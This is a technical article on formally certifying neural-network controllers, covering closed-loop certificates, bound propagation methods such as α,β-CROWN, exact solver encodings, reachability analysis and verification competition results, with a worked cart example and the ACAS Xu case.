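# Formal certification of learned controllers: what it guarantees, where it fails, and whether publication should require it

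## What a certificate for a learned controller says

A learned controller is a program that steers a machine, such as a drone, car, legged robot or spacecraft. Engineers train it on data instead of writing it by hand, and it is usually a neural network. Formal certification means proving mathematically that the machine, as described by a set of equations, will keep a stated property in every situation within a stated range. It draws on control theory, where such proofs go back more than a century, and on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves circuits and programs correct. It also raises the policy question of whether researchers should have to supply such a proof before they publish results about a learned controller.

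Learned controllers need proof because of the way engineers make them. A neural network passes its inputs through a sequence of layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. This function is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the behaviour looks right, either by trial and error (reinforcement learning) or by following demonstrations from a human operator or a conventional controller (imitation learning). Neither method generally guarantees that the network will behave as intended, as Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, and it can behave unsafely in edge cases.

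### Plant, controller and closed loop

Control engineers call the machine under control the plant. The plant's state at any moment is a list of numbers that, together with the command, is enough to predict what happens next. For a satellite holding its place near another satellite, the list has six numbers, three for relative position and three for velocity. The controller (often called a "policy" in machine-learning papers) is the function that turns measurements of the state into commands, which for the satellite are the thrust in each direction. Each command moves the plant to a new state, which leads to a new command. The plant and controller together form the closed loop.

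The plant is a function f with next state = f(x, u), where x is the state and u the command. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, substitute the controller u = π(x) to obtain a single function g, so that next state = g(x) = f(x, π(x)). A certificate is a claim about g, so facts about π alone are not enough to establish it. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, survey methods for checking properties of the network alone, of the form "if the input lies in this set, the output lies in that one". They do not cover whether the controller and plant together are safe. Even with a valid proof that a car's network never commands more than ten degrees of steering, the car can still leave the road, because small steering errors accumulate.

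A very small loop is enough to try out the methods of proof by hand. Its state is one number x, say the distance of a cart from its mark, and its plant is

next state = 1.2x + u.

With no command, the distance grows by a fifth at every step. The controller is a network with two ReLU neurons:

u = −0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x).

When x is positive, only the first neuron is active, and u = −0.7x. When x is negative, only the second is active; its output is −x, so u = 0.7·(−x), which is again −0.7x. The closed loop is therefore next state = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x. From x = 0.8, the network outputs −0.56 and the next state is 0.4. We want to know whether the set |x| ≤ 1 is forward invariant, which means that a run that starts inside the set never leaves it. We simplified this closed loop by hand, which nobody can do for a network with thousands of neurons. A verifier, the software that searches for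 the proof, starts instead from the plant's equation and the network's weights.

### Safety, stability and robustness

In control engineering, a closed loop is safe if no run from the allowed starting states ever enters a stated set of bad states. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, take this idea from older work on program verification, where a safety property is the claim that a bad thing never happens. Any violation occurs at an identifiable step, so a recording of one finite run is enough to refute the claim. The usual way to prove safety is to find a forward invariant set that contains all the starting states and none of the bad ones. Writers on AI safety use the word "safety" more loosely. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apply it to the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whatever their form.

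Stability concerns where the loop ends up. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) distinguishes three grades of stability. In the weakest, a state that starts close enough to the target stays close. Asymptotic stability adds that the state converges to the target, and exponential stability adds a minimum rate at which the distance shrinks. If a convergence claim sets no deadline, no finite recording can refute it, because a loop that has not yet converged may do so later. Safety and stability do not imply each other. A drone can hit a tree and still settle on its landing pad, or it can avoid every tree and circle forever.

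Robustness means that the property still holds under outside influences on the plant and errors in the controller's inputs, as long as these stay within stated bounds. Disturbances often weaken what can be proved. A drone in gusty wind, for example, will not stay still at one point. Dawson and colleagues give a weaker guarantee of this kind for loops in which neighbouring trajectories converge, showing that a bounded disturbance causes a tracking error bounded in proportion to the size of the disturbance.

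### The five parts

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property. The output is yes or no. A no usually comes with an example of failure, and a yes sometimes comes with a proof. For a learned controller it helps to divide the inputs a little further, because a claim can look strong while its starting states or its disturbances cover very little. A certificate then has five parts: a model of the closed loop, a set X of starting states, a set W that bounds the disturbances, a specification, and a proof. The general form is

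for all x in X and all w in W, the property holds,

where w stands for a whole sequence of disturbances, one for each step.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives a full definition for loops that run for a limited number of steps T. The table shows this definition next to the small example.

| Part | Akinwande and colleagues | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | equations of motion, network controller, length of a time step | next state = 1.2x + u, with the two-neuron network |
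| Starting states X | a set of initial states | all x with \|x\| ≤ 1 |
| Disturbances W | a set of admissible perturbations, which act at every step | none |
| Specification | every run reaches the goal set within T steps, and no run meets the unsafe states of any step | \|x\| ≤ 1 at every later step |
| Proof | the verifier's task | still to find |

This guarantee ends after T steps, whereas forward invariance has no time limit. In the reaching condition, the step of arrival may differ between starting states, but for each starting state the same step must work for every admissible disturbance.

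How useful a certificate is depends heavily on X and W. If X contains only the state x = 0, the small example has a valid but useless certificate. Enlarging X or W makes the claim stronger but usually harder to prove. The model matters just as much. Elimelech and colleagues note that even controllers designed to satisfy a specification are guaranteed to do so only under an assumed, often simplified, model.

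### Proof and approval

Outside mathematics, "certification" normally means written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements, as defined on the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) page *conformity assessment*. European aviation law defines it similarly. *Article 1* (2018), in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) edition of the EU's basic aviation regulation, defines certification as recognition, after an appropriate assessment, that a product, person or organisation complies with the applicable requirements. The certificate is the document that attests this.

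A mathematical certificate applies to a model of the closed loop, and anyone with the right software can check it without trusting its author. A regulator's certificate applies to a product, and its authority comes from the body that issued it and the assessment behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues use the word in both senses, for the "safety certification" of aircraft and medical devices and for the "proof certificate" that a verifier should produce for an AI system.

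Having one kind of certificate does not mean having the other. Kang and Kim list four conditions that an accepted proof of safety does not establish but that must hold before the deployed system is safe: the verifier accepts only genuine proofs, the axioms behind it are consistent, the formal definition of safety captures what people mean by safety, and the model matches the system in use. An approval process can examine at least the last two, by asking what the requirement is for and inspecting the machine, though it will rarely show that a property holds in all the cases a theorem would cover.

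Control theorists such as Dawson and colleagues also use "certificate" more narrowly, for a function whose properties prove a claim about the system. One example is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory and so proves convergence. A candidate function proves nothing until someone has shown that it meets the required conditions at every state in the set.

### Why passed tests are not enough

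Traditionally, as Liu and colleagues describe, engineers validated a network by evaluating it on a large collection of inputs and checking the outputs. The inputs are effectively infinite in number, so such a check always leaves gaps, and the small example shows what a gap can hide. Suppose a tester starts runs from 2,001 evenly spaced states: −1, −0.999, −0.998 and so on up to 1. Every run halves at each step and shrinks towards zero. Now add three neurons to the network, so that the command gains the term

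2000·[ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5005) + ReLU(x − 0.501)].

This term is zero everywhere except between 0.5 and 0.501, where it forms a spike of height 1. None of the 2,001 starting states lies inside the spike, and after one step every test run stays between −0.5 and 0.5, so the test results are exactly the same as before. Yet from x = 0.5005 the next state is about 1.25, which is outside the set. A finer grid could still miss a narrower spike.

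That spike is contrived, but a list of passed tests does not rule it out, and Liu and colleagues note that networks that perform well on a large sample may still fail in new situations or under adversarial attack. The same problem arises when the certificate itself is learned. Dawson and colleagues trained a network to serve as a Lyapunov function for a swinging pendulum by penalising violations of the Lyapunov conditions at 10,000 sampled states. They warn that a penalty of zero at every sample "does not guarantee that the certificate is valid".

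There are two apparent ways round this. One is that a digital computer has finitely many states, so that a tester could in principle try them all. Kang and Kim grant the point, and such a check would indeed be a proof, but a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states. Six state variables of 32 bits each, enough for the satellite, already allow more than 10⁵⁷ combinations. The other is to bound how steeply g can change between neighbouring states, in which case a sufficiently fine grid does cover the whole set. That works, and it works because the bound on steepness is itself a statement about all x, which needs its own proof. (Runs drawn at random do support a conclusion with a stated probability, which is a weaker kind of guarantee.)

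A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs without checking each one. Kang and Kim describe the usual method, which is to find an invariant, a property that holds in every starting state, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad event. Induction on the number of steps then covers runs of every length. In the small example, the candidate invariant is the set |x| ≤ 1, so the question about all future time reduces to whether one step keeps the state in that set, that is, whether 1.2x + u lies between −1 and 1 for every x between −1 and 1.

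### What a verifier can answer

A verifier looks for a proof of such a statement or for a counterexample, a state or input for which the specification fails. A genuine counterexample disproves the statement, as x = 0.5005 does for the network with the spike. Some tools search only for counterexamples, by running simulations and steering each new one towards a violation. This method, which Elimelech and colleagues call falsification, can treat the controller as a black box, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the specification holds. Kang and Kim prove that for programs in general, under mild conditions, any search with a computable rule for giving up will report no violation on infinitely many unsafe programs, however well it chooses its candidates.

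Verifiers that aim at proof typically give one of three answers, which the software that Li and colleagues describe prints as "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it handles. Liu and colleagues explain this as never answering "unknown" and never reporting a violation that is not real. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound.

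Many fast verifiers give up completeness for speed. They compute a set that contains every state the loop can reach in one step, but is larger and simpler in shape than the exact set. If this larger set lies inside the allowed region, the exact set does too, so the verifier can soundly return "verified". If part of it lies outside, the loop may actually leave the region, or the approximation may just be too loose, so the verifier has to refine its calculation or return "unknown". For the one-step question about |x| ≤ 1, the outcome therefore depends on how tightly the verifier can bound the network's command u over the whole interval.

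## Computing guaranteed bounds on a neural network's output

To answer the one-step question about |x| ≤ 1, a verifier must find lower and upper bounds on the next state, 1.2x + u, that hold for every x from −1 to 1. The loop simplifies to 0.5x, so the exact range is −0.5 to 0.5. The verifier works through the network neuron by neuron instead of simplifying the loop, and the range it computes may be wider. When the network has several inputs, the verifier does this for a box, in which each input varies independently between a lower and an upper limit.

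### Interval propagation

Interval bound propagation replaces the value of each input and neuron with an interval and works forward from the inputs. To add two intervals, the verifier adds their lower ends and their upper ends. Multiplying an interval by a weight scales both ends, and swaps them if the weight is negative. For a ReLU, the verifier only needs to apply the function to both ends, because its output never falls as its input rises.

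In the small example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1]. The command u = −0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x) therefore lies between −0.7 and 0.7. The plant's term, 1.2x, lies between −1.2 and 1.2. Adding the two ranges gives a next state between −1.9 and 1.9. That range extends past ±1, so these bounds don't prove that the next state stays in [−1, 1].

The range for u is exact, and the error enters only in the final addition. A next state of 1.9 would require both x = 1, so that 1.2x = 1.2, and x = −1, so that u = 0.7. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, but the loop is safe only because the command always opposes the state. Even an exact bound on the controller's output can therefore be useless for proving the closed loop safe. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes a trade-off between computing time and tightness,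 with interval propagation among the fastest and loosest methods.

### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

A verifier can track how the command depends on the state if its bounds are linear functions of x instead of plain numbers. α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues describe, works this way. Weighted sums are already linear, but a ReLU is not, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. Let z be the input to the ReLU, with lower and upper limits L and U over the box.

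| Range of z | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| U ≤ 0 (always off) | 0 | 0 |
| L ≥ 0 (always on) | z | z |
| L < 0 < U (unstable) | αz, for any α from 0 to 1 | U(z − L)/(U − L) |

The lines are exact for a neuron that is always off or always on. For an unstable neuron, the upper line runs from (L, 0) to (U, U), and the ReLU's graph never rises above it. The lower line, αz, is valid for every α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The choice of α therefore affects how tight the bound is, but not whether it holds.

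The plant's equations usually contain other nonlinear terms, which the verifier bounds in a similar way. For a product xy with x ≥ Lx and y ≥ Ly, (x − Lx)(y − Ly) cannot be negative, and expanding it gives the linear lower bound xy ≥ Ly·x + Lx·y − Lx·Ly. The sine curve bends downwards between 0 and π, so a chord lies below it and a tangent above it. Between −π and 0 it bends upwards, so the chord lies above it and the tangent below. With such rules, α,β-CROWN can treat the plant and controller as one formula and bound the next state directly.

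### Working backwards from the output

The verifier takes the formula for the quantity being bounded and replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse.

Both neurons in the example have L = −1 and U = 1, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. For the next state this gives

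1.2x − 0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x)
≤ 1.2x − 0.7·αx + 0.7·(0.5 − 0.5x)
= (0.85 − 0.7α)x + 0.35.

The coefficient of x is positive for every α between 0 and 1, so the upper bound is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1.2 − 0.7α. The same steps give a lower bound of (0.85 − 0.7α)x − 0.35, which is smallest at x = −1, where it equals −(1.2 − 0.7α). With α = 0, the next state lies within ±1.2, which is tighter than ±1.9 but does not prove that |x| ≤ 1 is forward invariant. With α = 1, the next state lies within ±0.5, which is the exact range and proves invariance. Any α from 2/7 to 1 is enough for the proof.

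The best slope depends on which quantity is being bounded. For the command alone, the same method gives u ≤ 0.35 − (0.35 + 0.7α)x, whose largest value is 0.7 + 0.7α, at x = −1. Here α = 0 yields the exact limit of 0.7 and α = 1 yields 1.4, although α = 0 is the worst choice for the closed loop. α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts its slopes for each bound by gradient ascent, a step-by-step numerical search, as its developers explain in the competition report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

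In a network with many layers, the verifier replaces the ReLUs of the last layer, multiplies by that layer's weights to get an expression in the outputs of the layer before, and repeats this until it has a linear function of the inputs. It minimizes this function over the box by setting each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative. The method needs L and U for every neuron along the way. According to Li and colleagues, running the same backward calculation with that neuron as the output gives the tightest bounds, and one such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient calculation in training.

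### Splitting the box

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can cut the box into smaller ones and bound each separately. In a smaller box each z has a narrower range, so fewer neurons are unstable and the lines fit more closely. Suppose the verifier had kept α = 0 and cut the example at x = 0. On [0, 1], ReLU(x) is always on and ReLU(−x) is always off, so the next state is exactly 0.5x, which lies between 0 and 0.5. On [−1, 0], the next state lies between −0.5 and 0, so two pieces are enough to complete the proof. Even plain intervals succeed with four pieces. On [0.5, 1], for instance, 1.2x lies between 0.6 and 1.2 and u lies between −0.7 and −0.35, so the next state lies between −0.1 and 0.85.

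Branch and bound turns this into an algorithm:

1. Put the whole box on a list of undecided boxes.
2. Take boxes from the list and compute bounds for each.
3. Discard every box on which the bounds prove the property.
4. Cut each remaining box in two and put both halves back on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the algorithm returns "verified". Li and colleagues process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. The running time depends heavily on where each box is cut. One rule cuts the longest side. Another multiplies each side's length by the absolute value of the corresponding input's coefficient in the linear bound and cuts the side with the largest product, because the bound varies most along that side.

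Alongside the proof, α,β-CROWN searches for counterexamples by projected gradient descent, which moves trial inputs toward a violation and puts back any that leave the box. If a trial input violates the property, the tool returns "falsified". If time runs out with boxes still on the list, it returns "unknown".

A verifier can find the hidden spike that all 2,001 test runs of the controller missed. Suppose it halves undecided boxes and tries the midpoint of each. Away from the spike, the linear bounds soon become exact, and the verifier discards those boxes. After eleven halvings it reaches the box from 0.5 to about 0.501, whose midpoint is a counterexample because it leads to a next state of about 1.23. If the spike were half as wide, the verifier would need one more halving to find it, while a grid of tests would need twice as many points.

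Splitting requires much more computation as the number of inputs grows. To halve each of six state variables five times, a verifier needs 32⁶ boxes, more than a billion, unless it can discard large boxes early. For images, with thousands of inputs, verifiers more often split on an unstable neuron, treating "z ≥ 0" and "z ≤ 0" as separate cases. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for additional adjustable numbers that include these conditions in the linear bounds. Everett describes another way to reduce computation when the goal is to find the range of outputs. Running the network on random inputs gives a range that it certainly attains, so a box whose computed bounds already lie inside that range needs no further splitting.

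Control problems rarely involve just a single inequality on a box. The property |next state| ≤ 1 consists of two inequalities, and α,β-CROWN proves each separately. If the states of interest form a disc, the user encloses the disc in a square and uses the verifier to prove that every point of the square either lies outside the disc or has the property. The verifier can discard a box once it has proved one of these alternatives for the whole box.

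### Exact encodings

Some verifiers write the network down without any approximation and ask a general-purpose solver whether a counterexample exists. For the upper limit in the example, the solver looks for numbers x, y₁ and y₂ such that

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y₁ = ReLU(x), y₂ = ReLU(−x), 1.2x − 0.7y₁ + 0.7y₂ > 1.

If no such numbers exist, the next state never exceeds 1.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a search through logical cases with a procedure for arithmetic. It can express a ReLU as a choice between two cases, either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. Once it fixes the choice for every neuron, only linear inequalities remain, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, solves quickly. The example has four combinations. If only the neuron for x or only the one for −x is on, the next state is 0.5x, which cannot exceed 1 in the box. Both neurons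 can be on, or both off, only at x = 0. The solver therefore rules out every counterexample. However, a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed how to avoid most of these cases. Their solver gives each neuron one variable for its value before the ReLU and another for its value after, and lets these pairs temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repairs broken pairs one at a time, much as the simplex method repairs values outside their limits, and only occasionally splits a neuron into its two cases. They tested it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier specialised tools had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Among other properties, they proved that the networks always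 output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

A mixed-integer encoding describes the same choice with a variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − L(1 − a), y ≤ U·a.

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. Commercial solvers accept problems in this form and run their own branch and bound on the values of a. Everett warns that solving often takes prohibitively long for networks of reasonable size. Li and colleagues add that exact solvers make little use of graphics processors, and that mixed-integer encodings suit only networks built from straight-line pieces. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can combine the approaches by passing a mixed-integer problem to such a solver, with tight values of L and U from its own linear bounds.

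### Why some questions take exponential time

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in NP. Here the solution is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network once. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. No known algorithm solves them in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

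Exact bounds are hard to compute because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. Each variable x can take any value from 0 to 1, so the network also adds x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The sum of all these terms is the output of a small ReLU network, and it can reach zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding the exact minimum output of any ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle fast, and solving these puzzles is an NP-complete problem.

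For a controller, this means that no verifier can be expected to be both complete and fast on every network, whatever hardware it runs on. The result concerns the worst case and does not predict how long a particular network will take to verify. Ladner and colleagues include 100 puzzles of this type, with up to 100 variables, in their competition, and four tools solved all of them. The result also implies that, although a counterexample is short and easy to check, proving that none exists may take an exponentially long argument. The competition requires tools to submit their counterexamples but does not yet require proofs.

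### What linear relaxations cannot prove

Faster verifiers give up completeness, but some give tighter bounds than others. If a solver lets the variable a in the mixed-integer encoding take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L). These describe a triangle, the tightest convex region around a single ReLU as a function of z. The linear method uses lines that are edges of this triangle or, for α strictly between 0 and 1, pass through its corner at zero. Solving this relaxed problem exactly with a linear-programming solver takes longer than the linear method but can give tighter bounds.

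Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 years of processor time to find the exact optimum of the relaxed problem for image classifiers trained on standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs. Compared with the faster methods' bounds, the exact optimum hardly narrowed the gap between the largest disturbance a verifier can prove harmless and the smallest one found to break the classifier in an attack by projected gradient descent. This experimental evidence comes only from image classifiers, but it suggests that better tuning of the slopes will not make most failed proofs succeed.

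The same obstacle appears in the cart controller if its network has two extra neurons that add 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) to the command. The two terms cancel for every x, so the closed loop is still 0.5x, but the linear method bounds each neuron separately. Its upper line for 2·ReLU(x) is x + 1, and its lower line for ReLU(2x) is some multiple of x, so the upper bound on the next state becomes 1.35 plus a multiple of x. At x = 0 this bound is 1.35 whatever the slopes are, and the proof fails. Splitting the box at x = 0 makes every neuron linear on each half, and the bounds become exact again.

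*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) obtains a tighter relaxation than the triangle by treating the weighted sum and the ReLU together, as one function of all the neuron's inputs. In its experiments, a fast algorithm based on this relaxation outperformed the best possible algorithm based on the triangle. The paper also notes that computing the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem. An "unknown" from a relaxation without splitting is therefore weak evidence against a controller.

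### Network sizes and solving times in practice

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, runs them on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

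α,β-CROWN came first with 3,164 questions solved, or 94 per cent: 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. The third-placed tool, PyRAT, solved 2,679. Almost a third of the questions came from one benchmark, about sentence classifiers with some 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved every one. Without it, its share is 91 per cent. The table gives a selection of benchmarks, with average time limits.

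| Benchmark | Network's task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 80 of 80 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| LinearizeNN | Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min | 60 of 60 |
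| ViT | Image classification with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR100 | Image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

In 2017, the original checks of the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of about two minutes per question. Much of the improvement comes from combining linear bounds with branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that optimises the slope α but never splits, proved 544 properties, while the winner proved 1,982. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of splitting, because the creators of some benchmarks had removed questions that simple linear bounds could settle, and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

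The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN answered every question about a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those questions let only one pixel vary. It answered only 62 per cent of the questions about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Training and width also affect difficulty. Kaulen, who supplied a benchmark of deliberately hard questions, first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. It failed to finish 5 per cent within the limit of 1,000 seconds per question. For one pair of classifiers, the unfinished share was 7 per cent for the narrower version and 14 per cent for the wider one.

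The benchmarks behind these solved shares are not a random sample of practical problems. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, which favours problems the tools can already handle. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed several of the benchmarks, including LSNC-ReLU, ViT and CIFAR100. A solved question counts as a proof only if the tool's code and arithmetic are free of errors.

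Controllers have far fewer inputs than image classifiers, but their proofs have to cover much larger regions. An image benchmark typically covers small changes to one picture, whereas the cersyve benchmark covers a whole bounded state space, with the plant's equations built into the network. Such proofs can be difficult even for small networks. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties of the LSNC-ReLU network, which has just 275 parameters and includes a learned model of the drone.

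## Proving where the controlled system can go in a fixed time

For the cart, bounding one step was enough because that step maps the set |x| ≤ 1 into itself. Often nobody knows such a set, or the question covers only a limited time, such as whether a car will keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. Reachability analysis can be used in these cases. It follows a whole set of states forward in time. The reachable set at step k is the set of all states the closed loop can be in after k steps from an allowed starting state.

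### Enclosing one step after another

As for a single step, a verifier computes a larger, simpler set that encloses the exact one. The first enclosure, R₀, is the set X of starting states. From each enclosure Rₖ, the verifier computes the next one, Rₖ₊₁, such that

f(x, π(x), w) lies in Rₖ₊₁ for every x in Rₖ and every w in W,

where the plant f now also depends on w, the disturbance during that step. Li and colleagues do this with α,β-CROWN by putting all possible next states in a box and using that box as the input for the following step.

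By induction, the state after k steps always lies in the enclosure Rₖ. If none of the enclosures up to step T touches the unsafe set, no run enters that set within T steps. To prove that every run reaches the goal set, the verifier needs an enclosure that lies entirely inside it.

For the cart, linear bounds with α = 1 give exact enclosures of ±0.5, ±0.25 and so on, down to about ±0.03 after five steps. If a gust can push the cart by up to 0.1 per step, each step also widens the enclosure by 0.1 on both sides, so the enclosures become ±0.6, ±0.4, ±0.3 and so on, approaching ±0.2.

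Real machines keep moving between control steps. When the plant is modeled by a differential equation, the verifier must also enclose this motion, because it could otherwise miss a run that passes through a thin obstacle between two checks.

### How errors compound

With looser bounds, the same calculation soon becomes useless because the computed range grows at every step. Plain intervals multiply its width by 1.9 per step, and linear bounds with α = 0 multiply it by 1.2.

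| Step | True range | Linear bounds, α = 0 | Plain intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.2 | ±1.9 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±1.44 | ±3.61 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±1.73 | ±6.86 |
| 4 | ±0.063 | ±2.07 | ±13.0 |
| 5 | ±0.031 | ±2.49 | ±24.8 |

After five steps, the interval enclosure is almost 800 times too wide. No run can reach a state between 0.5 and 1.9 after one step, but the calculation for the second step includes all of these states and adds its own error. Everett identifies this as a fundamental difficulty of loops that contain networks, since the network's outputs affect its later inputs. He also notes that some published methods assume the controller could give its extreme commands at every state, as plain intervals do here.

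Enclosures can grow even when the bounds on each step are exact. Suppose a state has two variables and each step rotates it by 45 degrees around the target. A square of starting states turns without growing. But the smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide, and the next enclosure is computed from this box. After eight steps, the square is back in its original position, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide.

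### Remedies and their cost

One remedy is to use shapes that fit better than upright boxes. A zonotope, a symmetrical shape with flat sides that can face any direction, can represent the turned square exactly. The verifier CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can also have curved sides. Such shapes take more numbers to describe, and nonlinear steps keep adding more. In long calculations, tools must therefore periodically simplify the shapes, which enlarges them again.

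Another way is to bound several steps at once. The state after five steps is a single function of the starting state, g(g(g(g(g(x))))), and the verifier can bound this function directly. In the rotation example, eight steps return every state to where it started, so the bound is exact. However, the formula grows with each step. Five steps of the cart contain ten ReLUs instead of two, and the formula for a large network over hundreds of steps soon becomes unmanageable. The tools CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models as a compromise. These describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval for the error, which preserves much of the connection between the current and starting states.

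The verifier can also split the starting set and follow each piece separately. With plain intervals, each piece of the cart's starting set becomes 1.9 times as wide at every step, while its centre moves towards zero. Cutting the starting set into 26 equal pieces is enough to prove that the cart stays within ±1 for five steps, while a proof for ten steps needs 614 pieces. As with one-step bounds, each additional state variable multiplies the number of pieces.

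ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify controlled systems. In one task, described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), a network has to bring a quadrotor drone to a set altitude and keep it there. The tool CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes to prove that the network does this. CORA proved the same property in 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of six variables.

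### What a finished proof covers

A reachability proof covers only the first T steps of runs that start in X. A car that provably keeps its distance for five seconds may hit the car in front in the sixth. If a later enclosure fits inside the starting set, as ±0.5 fits inside ±1 for the cart, the same argument applies again from that point, so the time limit disappears. Otherwise, a guarantee without a time limit needs a different kind of certificate, such as a Lyapunov function.

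A proof can fail even when the system meets its specification, so verifiers also search for actual violations. CORA starts by simulating random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA checks that run again with reachability analysis, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors.

### ACAS Xu: proofs about single networks

Many published proofs about controllers skip these difficulties by considering only the network. In the best-known example, Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's original controller was a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The prototype networks that could replace it need less than three megabytes.

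Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically (nine values). Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties.

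| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | proved for 41, 4 timed out |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | proved for all |
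| For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out |
| With large vertical separation and previous advice "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated |
| Advice is consistent in a given region (three properties) | 1 each | proved |

Katz and colleagues considered the 35 violations acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. But for those 35 networks, a sufficiently distant intruder does not always lead to "clear of conflict" under the conditions tested. The other violation confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had already shown, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining.

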